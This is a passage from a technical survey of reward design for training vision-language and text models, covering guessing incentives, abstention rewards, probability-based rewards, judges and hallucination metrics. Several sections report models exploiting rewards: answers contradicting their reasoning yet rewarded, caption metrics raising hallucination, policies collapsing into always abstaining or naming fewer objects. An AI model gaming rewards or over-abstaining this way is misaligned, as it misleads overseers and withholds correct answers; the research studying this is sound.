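A rollout can also describe an image wrongly and still reach the right answer. To test how much training depends on the images, Zhang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on about 2,100 geometry problems, replacing every figure with either a blank image or a random figure from another problem. The table shows average scores on four visual mathematics benchmarks, which kept their normal images.

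| Images during training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Correct figures | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| Blank images | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| Random figures | 42.5 | 54.2 |

The smaller model got about half of the normal gain without any correct figures, and the larger model got all of it. Random figures did slightly better than correct ones, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

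Before training, the 7B model solved 9.7% of the geometry problems even with blank images. In those cases it made up a diagram, reasoned about it and reached the right number, so the reward was 1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mainly strengthens the reasoning of the underlying language model. Their breakdown of MathVerse supports this. After normal training, the 7B model gained 5.0 points on questions whose text states most of the problem, but only 1.7 on those where most of the information is in the diagram.

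The trained model still uses images when it answers. With blank images at test time, its average score across the four benchmarks fell from 53.5 to 30.7. But all four test mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show whether training without images makes a model worse at describing photographs.

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the 1/0 reward and had another model judge whether each rollout's reasoning supported its final answer. In one of their examples, the model derives X = −11 but then gives 10 as its final answer, which is correct. Accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from correct answers that the reasoning didn't support.

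The share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their reasoning peaked at about 51% after 20 to 30 training steps and then declined. The share of all answers that contradicted their reasoning rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. *CORA* (2026) describes the same gap between reasoning and answer, and points out that most methods still reward only the final output.

To close the gap, Jia and colleagues rank the correct rollouts in each group. A language model reads them side by side and sorts them into tiers by the quality of their reasoning. With $n$ correct rollouts, one that beats $b$ others and ties with $c$ gets the score

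$$s=\frac{b+\tfrac12 c}{n-1}.$$

The program subtracts the average score of the correct rollouts from each correct rollout's score and adds the result to its 1/0 reward. Suppose four rollouts are correct, and the judge puts one first, two in a tie and one last. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. A wrong answer still gets 0, even if its reasoning is good.

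This raised the share of correct and consistent answers to 54.7% and accuracy to 55.9%, compared with 52.3% and 53.8% when each rollout was scored separately. But the judge reads only text, and when it scores rollouts separately, it is instructed not to treat a detail as an error if it could plausibly come from the image. A rollout that describes a toaster that isn't in the image and then reasons soundly about it can get a high score, and the consistency measure wouldn't catch the error either.

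Hu and colleagues' method, EASE (Evidence-Anchored Spatial Attention), takes the image into account. When a vision-language model writes a token, it gives each part of the image a weight, called attention, that determines how much that part influences the result. They compared these weights with the regions that held the evidence for each answer, using a Qwen3-VL-4B model trained with a 1/0 reward. The further the attention was from the evidence, the more likely the model was to hallucinate.

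EASE therefore needs boxes around the relevant regions of each training image. If the question is about chairs, the boxes go around the chairs. Where a dataset has no boxes, one step extracts phrases for the relevant objects from the question and answer, grounding models locate them, and automatic checks remove bad boxes. A program turns the boxes into a target distribution $P_{\text{target}}$, with a smooth peak over each box and 10% of the weight spread evenly over the image. Training then minimises

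$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+0.001\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{model}}\,\|\,P_{\text{target}}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss and $P_{\text{model}}$ is the model's attention over the image. The second term averages over sampled tokens from correct rollouts only, because attention in a failed rollout may be a poor example to build on. The policy never gets the boxes as input, so it doesn't need them after training.

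Compared with DAPO on the same data, EASE raised the average score by 2.5 to 3.1 points on three models. Its effect on hallucination varied more:

| Model | POPE, DAPO | POPE, EASE | HallusionBench, DAPO | HallusionBench, EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.3 | 87.9 | 56.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 89.5 | 90.8 | 71.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.1 | 89.6 | 73.6 | 77.8 |

The improvement is consistent, but a model can attend to the right region and still misread it. *VES-RFT* (2026) compares the model's predictions with and without the image instead of using boxes. It gives a higher reward when seeing the image makes the answer both more confident and more accurate.

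### When guessing pays

With a 1/0 reward, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, so the policy has nothing to lose by guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns $a$ and a wrong answer costs $w$. If the policy's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p-(1-p)w$ on average. This is more than $a$ when

$$p>\frac{a+w}{1+w}.$$

With the 1/0 reward, $a=w=0$ and the threshold is zero, so any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. With $a=0$ and $w=1$, the threshold is one half, so the policy should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A developer who wants answers only above 75% confidence can keep $a=0$ and set $w=3$.

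Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, uses the +1/0/−1 scoring in AA-Omniscience, a text-only test of factual knowledge. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, gave wrong answers to 51% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining while keeping $w=1$. They trained two small text models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The last two columns show the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

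| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test had only about 100 questions, but the pattern fits the rule. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so in the first row abstaining never earns more than guessing, and neither model abstained. In the last row, Granite abstained on every question. It had answered 47% of questions correctly before training, so at that accuracy answering every question would have earned about −0.06 per question, compared with 0.3 for abstaining.

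But Granite could have got a higher reward by answering some of the questions. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, it answered about a fifth of them and got 71% of those right. If it had kept answering those questions in the last row, its average reward on them would have been about 0.43, more than the 0.3 for abstaining.

On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite failed in the opposite way and did not learn to abstain. Before training, Granite's answer was "I don't know" on only 0.03% of these problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. It learned to abstain only after fine-tuning on examples that contained "I don't know".

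### Training models to abstain

Larger experiments on text models confirm that the +1/0/−1 reward reduces wrong answers. In *TruthRL* (2026), Wei, Yang and colleagues compared it with a reward that gives −1 for both abstaining and answering wrongly, which again sets the threshold at zero. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on CRAG, a factual benchmark, with retrieved documents in the prompt. Before this training, the model got 43.5% of the questions wrong. Training with the two-valued reward reduced that to 39.5%, and training with the three-valued reward reduced it to 19.4%.

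The headline measure, truthfulness, is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is exactly what the training rewards. It rose from 5.3 before training to 37.2. However, the model trained to abstain gave fewer right answers than the one trained with the two-valued reward. On CRAG, it got 56.6% right, compared with 60.3%. Over four benchmarks, the difference was 7.8 points.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same three-valued reward can also make a model abstain every time, and traced this to the way GRPO compares answers. Early in training, many of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions always get the higher reward. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is 2.65 whether $a$ is 0 or −0.9, so the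 threshold has no influence in these groups. Once the policy abstains in every rollout, all the rewards are equal and it stops learning.

KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other rollouts in the group. Abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any of them is right, and +1 if none is. Suppose the other seven rollouts in a group of eight all attempt an answer, each with chance $p$ of being right. Abstaining then has the higher expected reward only if $(1-p)^7>p$, which is when $p$ is below about 20%. The threshold under the fixed reward is 50%, so KARL favours answering much more.

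Training also has two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use the plain 1/0 reward, which lets the policy improve its answers before it learns to abstain. In the second, all questions use the new reward. When every question in the first stage used the 1/0 reward, the policy stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't reverse this.

The results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, depend on the model:

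| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B: right / wrong / abstains | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong / abstains |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| 1/0 | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| +1/0/−1 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

KARL gives more right answers than the fixed three-valued reward on both models, but also more wrong ones. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, KARL scores higher on Llama (26.0 against 23.4) but lower on Qwen (2.1 against 6.8). The 1/0 reward still produces the most right answers on both models, by more than ten points.

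For images, *SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy to state its confidence $c$ along with each answer. The reward includes a penalty of $(c-1)^2$ if the answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average penalty is $p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2$. This is smallest at $c=p$, so the policy minimizes this penalty by stating its true chance of being right. A user can choose a confidence threshold after training.

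SAVOR also rewards abstaining directly. The policy gains 0.25 for saying "I am not sure" when fewer than 40% of the group's rollouts are right, and loses 0.15 for saying it when at least 40% are right. The only penalty for a wrong answer is the confidence penalty. Leaving that penalty aside, the rule above gives $a=0.25$ and $w=0$, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being right exceeds 25%.

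With InternVL3-8B, ordinary GRPO made the model more accurate but more overconfident. On the adversarial part of POPE, GRPO raised the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.175 to 0.272, while SAVOR cut it to 0.085. When the models abstained on the 10% of questions where they were least confident, 10.8% of the remaining answers were wrong with GRPO and 6.2% with SAVOR.

SAVOR also lowered the CHAIR score, which measures invented objects in descriptions, from 8.3 to 6.2. But its reward for descriptions includes CHAIR, so the drop partly reflects training on the metric itself. Without the abstention reward, the MMHal-Bench score fell from 4.85 to 4.35, while the POPE score stayed almost the same. MMHal-Bench scores evasive answers higher than hallucinated ones, so replacing a bad guess with "I am not sure" raises the score.

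Abstaining for the right reason is harder to teach with a reward for the final answer alone. *HumblePRM* (2026) tested models on 931 questions about ambiguous images and counted an abstention only if the model said that the visual evidence was insufficient. The base model did this in 48.7% of cases, and a model trained with a final-answer reward did so in 48.3%. Rewarding each step of the reasoning raised the share to 61.6%. On clear images, the two rewards worked about equally well. *HumblePRM* attributes the gap on ambiguous images to the final-answer reward not distinguishing between missing the ambiguity and noticing it but answering anyway.

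A high refusal rate can therefore be misleading. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying images. Telling the models to refuse requests that "should not be answered", without mentioning evidence, raised the refusal rate by 18 to 41 percentage points. Fine-tuning raised it further, but some responses refused and also tried to answer.

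### Correct answers lost to abstention

When a model can abstain, it may lose some correct answers while fixing other errors, and net accuracy can hide those losses. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Jinyuan Zhang, 2026) counted both the lost answers and the fixed errors, starting from a Qwen2.5-VL-3B model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions.

The test had 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones. In the unanswerable ones, the right option was missing, the options didn't fit the question, or the image didn't. Every question included "none of the above" as an option.

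| Method | Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | Correct answers lost | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.6% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
| EmbLoRA | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% losses allowed | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| ReFrain's scorer at its default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |

EmbLoRA, which fine-tunes the model with an added signal of how well image and text match, lowered accuracy by a net of only 0.37 points. After the fine-tuning, the model got 62 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and it corrected 41 earlier mistakes.

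ReFrain leaves the answering model unchanged. A small classifier uses the model's first output scores to estimate how likely the question is to be answerable, and a program replaces the answer with "none of the above" if the estimate is too low. The developer uses a separate set of questions to choose the cutoff, based on how many correct answers they are willing to lose. The number lost on new questions can differ from that limit.

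ReFrain's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller on a second set of images, which included 912 answerable questions. ReFrain lost no correct answers on this set, while fine-tuning on refusals lost four but fixed five errors. Fine-tuning's rate of correct abstention was also 4.9 points higher than ReFrain's with the 0.5% limit. None of the methods compared used reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't measure how many correct answers a model would lose on these questions if it were trained with a reward like SAVOR's.

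## Why are open-ended answers hard to score against a reference?

A request such as "Describe this picture" has many correct answers, and no reference lists everything that is true of the picture. A program that scores a description therefore has to handle true statements that the reference leaves out and correct statements that are worded differently. Researchers have based the score on words shared with the reference, the probability the policy assigns to the reference, a judge's verdict, and keywords from the reference.

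### What the reference leaves out

The reference caption for the kitchen photograph mentions the kettle and the chairs but not the cat. Suppose a program compares the objects in each answer with those in the caption. Precision is then the share of the answer's objects that appear in the caption, and recall is the share of the caption's objects that appear in the answer. F1 is again their harmonic mean.

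| Answer names | All true? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, chairs, cat (A) | Yes | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Kettle, chairs, toaster (B) | No | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Kettle, chairs | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The policy gets the same reward for mentioning a cat that is in the image but missing from the reference as it does for inventing a toaster. It gets the highest reward when it leaves the cat out, so training teaches it to omit whatever annotators tend to omit. Using recall alone, without precision, would be worse because the policy could add any number of invented objects without penalty.

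Collecting more captions per image helps, but rare details can still be missed. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, found that five captions per image, the most that common datasets offered, were too few to capture how most people would describe it. They collected 50 per image for two test sets. If one annotator in ten mentions a small detail, all five captions will omit it 59% of the time, but all 50 almost never will. If one annotator in a hundred mentions it, all 50 will omit it 61% of the time. Collecting 50 captions per image would also be expensive for training sets, which are much larger than test sets.

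*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, a measure of invented objects in captions. With human captions as the only reference, CHAIR marked too many objects as invented, because people often don't mention everything in a scene. Using only object labels also gave hallucination rates that were too high. MSCOCO labels dining tables, for example, but people call many other things a "table". CHAIR therefore accepts an object if it appears in either source.

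### Counting shared words

CIDEr, the measure that Vedantam and colleagues proposed, compares the wording of a caption with that of the references. A program reduces each word to its stem and lists all sequences of one to four words. It weights each sequence by how often it occurs in the sentence, multiplied by the logarithm of the total number of images divided by the number whose captions contain it. Common sequences such as "on a" therefore count for little. For sequences of length $n$, the score is

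$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(c,S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

where $c$ is the new caption, $s_1,\dots,s_m$ are the references in the set $S$, and $g^n$ is the vector of weights. Each term is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when the sentences share nothing. The final score averages the four lengths.

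CIDEr takes little compute and needs no second model. But it measures how much a caption resembles what people typically write, so a word that is missing from the references lowers the score whether it is true or false.

The weighting also penalizes invented objects only slightly if they are common. Suppose kettles appear in the captions of 1% of images, chairs in 10%, cats in 4% and tables in 20%. If only these single words count, answer A has a similarity of 0.85 with the kitchen caption. An answer that invents a table instead of a cat gets 0.95, because "table" is common and adds little to the vector. Vision-language models tend to invent such common objects.

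*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret et al., 2016) used CIDEr as a reward. For each image, the model writes one caption by sampling and another by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at every step. The advantage of the sampled caption is its CIDEr score minus the greedy caption's score. Training makes every word in the sampled caption more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO is similar but compares each answer with the average of its group. Self-critical training raised the best CIDEr score on the official MSCOCO test from 104.9 to 114.7 (values multiplied by 100).

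Rohrbach and colleagues then checked what this did to hallucination. They compared five captioning models before and after self-critical training:

| Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | Captions with an invented object, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
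| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for all five models. Hallucination rose for the three models with attention, which were also the most accurate to begin with. It stayed the same for a fourth model and fell for the fifth. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) later also reported higher caption scores and more hallucination after self-critical training.

However, the size of the effect depends on how the model generates its captions. The table uses beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial captions at each step. With greedy decoding, only 10.8% of Att2In's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image after self-critical training. Before that training, greedy decoding produced more hallucinations than beam search, so for this model the reward may have reduced hallucinations in greedy captions and increased them in beam-search captions.

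Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr doesn't penalise invented objects enough. In one of their examples, a caption that correctly describes a woman talking on a phone scores 0.54. Another caption adds that she is sitting on a bench and scores 0.87, although there is no bench. The longer caption presumably shares more phrases with the references.

Training one captioning model to produce captions that a second network would classify as human-written had the opposite effect. The model's CIDEr score fell from 100.4 to 79.3, but the share of its captions with an invented object also fell, from 10.7% to 8.2%.

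### The probability of the reference

Newer methods use the policy's own probabilities instead of comparing wording. Researchers developed them for text-only models that reason before they answer, and almost all the evidence on them comes from text.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. The policy reads a question $x$ and writes its reasoning $z$. A program then appends the reference answer $y^*$ and computes the probability that the policy would have written it. This probability is the reward. If exactly one string counts as correct, it equals the average 1/0 reward over all the answers the policy might have given:

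$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\big]=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z).$$

Scoring a single sampled answer gives only a 0 or a 1, so the probability of the reference answer is a less noisy measure of how good the reasoning was. Using this probability also removes the need for a matching rule or a judge. Each update makes reasoning with an above-average reward more likely. It also makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning, with a weight equal to the reward.

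Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many fields. The 8B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, rose from 59.8% to 67.2%. When a trained judge model supplied the reward instead, the score reached 65.9%. The two methods were about equal for the smaller models.

The equation fails when there are several correct answers. Suppose the question is "What is on the counter?" and the reference is "kettle". After one line of reasoning, the policy assigns a probability of 90% to "electric kettle" and 5% to "kettle". Its answer is right at least 95% of the time, but the reward is 0.05. After another line of reasoning, it assigns 80% to "toaster", which is wrong, and 20% to "kettle", and the reward rises to 0.2.

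Zhou and colleagues avoided most of this problem by keeping only questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens. In a test on mathematics, they also added equivalent forms of each answer, such as 1.6 for 8/5, which improved results slightly. A description, however, has too many equivalent forms to list. *DARL* (2026), a follow-up to this line of work, aims to make probability rewards more tolerant of diverse answers.

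Length causes a further problem, since the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replace the product with the mean. They give the example of two pieces of reasoning after which the three tokens of a reference have these probabilities:

| Token probabilities | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0063 | 0.537 |
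| 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0315 | 0.55 |

A small change in one token's probability can multiply the product of the token probabilities by five but barely move their mean. If the reward uses the mean, a single unexpected synonym therefore can't ruin the score for otherwise good reasoning.

RLPR also corrects for references that are easy to guess. It computes the mean probability $r'$ of the reference without reasoning, subtracts it from the mean probability $r$ with reasoning, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The reward is therefore positive only if reasoning makes the reference more likely. RLPR also removes questions from training if their rollouts all get similar rewards.

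With Qwen2.5-7B, RLPR averaged 53.6 on seven text benchmarks, compared with 49.4 for VeriFree and 52.6 for a rule-based 1/0 reward. On TheoremQA, a set of science problems, it scored 55.4. When Yu and colleagues instead used the likelihood of the whole sequence as the reward, the score fell to 33.5, below the untrained model's 41.4.

The mean token probability can hide an important error, especially in a long description. Suppose the reference caption has 20 tokens, and faulty reasoning cuts the probability of "kettle" from 0.9 to 0.1 while leaving the others unchanged. The mean falls by only 0.04, even though the policy has missed the main object. Most of the tokens in a caption are grammar and phrasing, and a policy can predict many of them without the image.

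The rewards in VeriFree and RLPR don't score the answer that the policy would give. VeriFree doesn't have the policy write an answer in training, and RLPR replaces the policy's answer with the reference before computing the reward. Two RLPR rollouts with the same reasoning therefore get the same reward even if their answers differ. Neither method penalizes a hallucinated object, such as a toaster, that appears only in the final description.

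### What happens with long answers

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards on short and long answers, using two text-only 3B models. They also tested the logarithm of the reference's probability,

$$\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)=\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t}),$$

which adds up over the tokens and so doesn't shrink to nothing as the answer gets longer.

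On short mathematics answers, all the rewards worked about equally well when Llama gave its most likely answer. It got 43% to 44% of the problems in the MATH benchmark right with each one. When Llama sampled its answers instead, the log-probability reward did worse than VeriFree's, with 35% correct compared with 41%.

The long answers were mathematical proofs and replies to everyday instructions. The table shows perplexity, which is low when the model gives the reference text a high probability. A value of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.4 per token.

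| Training | Proofs, Llama | Proofs, Qwen | Instructions, Llama | Instructions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 3.27 | 3.85 | 4.04 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 3.62 | 3.27 | 4.84 | 3.66 |
| Mean token probability (as in RLPR) | 3.05 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 2.46 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |

Training with VeriFree's reward, which is the probability of the whole reference answer, did not improve the models on proofs. If each token has a probability of 0.4, a 100-token reference has a probability of about $10^{-40}$, so every rollout gets a reward of practically zero. On instructions, the reward helped one model a little and made the other worse. Using the mean probability or the log-probability as the reward worked, but only as well as supervised fine-tuning, which is simpler and takes less compute.

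The models trained with these two rewards had also nearly stopped reasoning. Llama's reasoning before a proof shrank from 474 tokens to 9, of which about 5 were formatting. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that before training, shorter reasoning was associated with a higher log-probability of the reference, which would push the policy towards shorter reasoning from the start. When they penalised short reasoning or held the policy closer to the original model, the reasoning stayed long but the results got worse. They note that in earlier work JEPO, a related method, eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers, with about ten times as much training.

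This result is discouraging for reducing hallucination because, once the reasoning is gone, a log-probability reward amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the reference, with the same incentive to guess. But the experiment measured only how well the models predicted the references, not whether their answers were true.

### A judge that reads the reference

A judge is a general-purpose model prompted to decide whether the policy's answer is correct, given the question and the reference. It can recognise "electric kettle" as a match for "kettle".

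*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such decisions are right. It contains 1,000 reasoning questions with reference answers, each paired with one correct and one incorrect response that at least two people checked. The answers are numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice selections or short text. A second benchmark, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 responses on which five strong judges split three to two.

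| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (a rule-based program) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |

The scores on the hard set look better than they are because 709 of its 1,000 responses are incorrect. A program that marked every response incorrect would score 70.9%, almost as high as GPT-4o.

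Model judges rely heavily on the reference. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on VerifyBench fell from 95.8% to 78.9% without it, because the model had to work out the answer itself. Even with a reference, judges typically erred by comparing how the two answers were written. They rejected lists that had the right values in a different order and formulas that needed simplifying before they matched. They also had trouble with text answers that had to match the reference in meaning. Qwen3-32B judged 90.4% of these correctly and GPT-4o 85.3%.

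Newer judges do somewhat better. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) reports 96.3% on VerifyBench and 90.3% on the hard set for GPT-5.4-Mini with an ordinary prompt. The paper's method adds small programs that handle recurring errors, and reaches 96.8% and 92.4%. Some of the remaining disagreement has no general solution, because whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. If the reference answer is 1 + π, for example, 1 + 3.14 is wrong in an exact calculation but may be fine in an applied problem.

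Even a low error rate affects training. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and the judge independently accepts each one with 5% probability. It will accept at least one in 34% of such groups. If it accepts exactly one, GRPO reinforces that answer as strongly as if it were the only correct one.

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with several judges. The model improved most with the judges that scored well on VerifyBench, such as gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B. Weak judges could leave it worse than before training.

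These accuracy figures don't apply to descriptions, because Yan and colleagues excluded open-ended questions. VerifyBench checks whether an answer means the same as the reference, but a good description usually doesn't, because it contains different details from the reference caption. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of such rewards, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe judges' scores on tasks with several valid outcomes as proxies for the real objective.

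### Keywords from the reference

A judge is also slow because it has to process every rollout. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model only once per question, before training, to turn the reference into a list of things that a simple program can check. They call the method RLVRR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards.

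The language model first identifies the key points that an answer should cover. For each key point, it then picks out short keywords from the reference, which together make up about 15% of the text. During training, the program finds these keywords in the rollout and lists them in order, including repeats. With $M$ key points, the content reward is

$$r_c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\mathrm{len}\big(\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m,K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\mathrm{len}(K_z^m),\mathrm{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

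where $K_z^m$ is the list of keywords for key point $m$ in the reference, $K_y^m$ is the list found in the rollout, and LCS is the longest sequence that appears in both in the same order, possibly with gaps. Each question has three references, and the program uses the best match for each key point.

The style reward comes from short Python functions that the language model also writes in advance. They check properties such as length and formatting, and the model gives each function a weight. The total reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

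Jiang and colleagues trained text-only models with GRPO on 10,000 prompts, with references written by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows average scores on five instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training of the base model | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Fine-tuning, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| GRPO with BLEU (word overlap) | 23.8 | 31.6 |
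| GRPO with RLPR's reward | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| GRPO with a judge and a checklist | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| GRPO with RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR did best on both models, and computing its reward added less than 1% to the resources needed for training with random rewards. Word overlap did worse than fine-tuning on the same number of examples, which suggests that the choice of keywords matters. RLVRR outperformed fine-tuning on ten times as much data by 0.6 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger, so Jiang and colleagues overstate the difference when they call it substantial.

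None of the five benchmarks tests for hallucination, and the formula shows why a model could improve on them without hallucinating less. Suppose the kitchen caption yields one key point with the keywords "kettle" and "chairs", in that order. Answers A and B both contain the two keywords in the right order, so each gets a content reward of 1. The program doesn't check for cats or toasters, so mentioning the cat doesn't raise the reward and mentioning the toaster doesn't lower it, unless the extra words exceed a length limit.

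Some correct descriptions also lose points. "Two chairs and a kettle" has the keywords in the opposite order from the reference, so the longest common sequence has length 1 and the reward is 0.5. "There is no kettle and there are no chairs" gets 1 because its keywords are in the same order as the reference, even though its meaning is the opposite. Repeating a keyword does lower the score, which stops the policy from writing "kettle" over and over.

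### What an image adds

In most of these text-only experiments, the question and the reference contain everything a judge needs, but a picture contains facts that appear in neither. A judge that reads only the kitchen caption finds no support for the cat in answer A or the toaster in answer B. If it rejects whatever the caption doesn't mention, it rejects both, much as GPT-4 marked some correct sentences as hallucinated in the HA-DPO experiments. If it scores by plausibility, it may well prefer the toaster, since kitchens contain toasters more often than cats.

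Researchers have tried few of these rewards on images. Yu and colleagues left multimodal models to future work and removed the questions with pictures from TheoremQA. In captioning, *Multi-modal reward for visual relationships-based image captioning* (2023) combined CIDEr with a second term that measures the similarity between the caption and the image, computed by a separate network. A good caption that differs from the references can then still score well, provided the network measures that similarity accurately. With a complete list of the objects in the image, a program could distinguish correct objects from incorrect ones in a caption without that network.

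## Can a list of the objects in the image serve as the reward?

A complete list of the objects in the kitchen photograph includes the cat but no toaster. With such a list, a program can tell answer A from answer B without a judge by looking up each object they name. The wording of the rest of the answer doesn't matter. But a policy can also raise this kind of reward by naming fewer objects.

### Counting invented objects

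CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), the measure that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, has two versions. One counts objects and the other counts captions:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{invented objects named}}{\text{all objects named}}\qquad\mathrm{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

To compute them, a program makes each word singular and uses a list of synonyms to match it to one of 80 types of object in MSCOCO, so "player" counts as a person. A special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program ignores objects outside the 80 types, such as kettles, but we will assume for now that the list of objects covers everything in the kitchen.

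Answer A names the kettle, the chairs and the cat, which are all on the list, so its $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 0. Answer B names a toaster instead of the cat, so its $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3. Answer C, "A kitchen.", names no objects and so invents none. If the reward is $1-\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$, A gets 1, B gets 2/3 and C gets 1. With the complete list, the reward ranks A above B, but C does as well as A despite saying almost nothing.

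This reward also discourages the policy from adding to a correct answer. Naming another object raises the expected reward only if its chance of being right is higher than the share of objects named so far that are correct. If all of them are correct, that share is 1, so another object can lower the reward but not raise it.

Shorter captions contain far fewer invented objects even without training. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this on InstructBLIP, a vision-language model from 2023, in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*. Invented objects appeared in 3.1% of the captions when they asked for a short caption and in 60.9% when they asked for a detailed description.

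### Rewarding coverage as well

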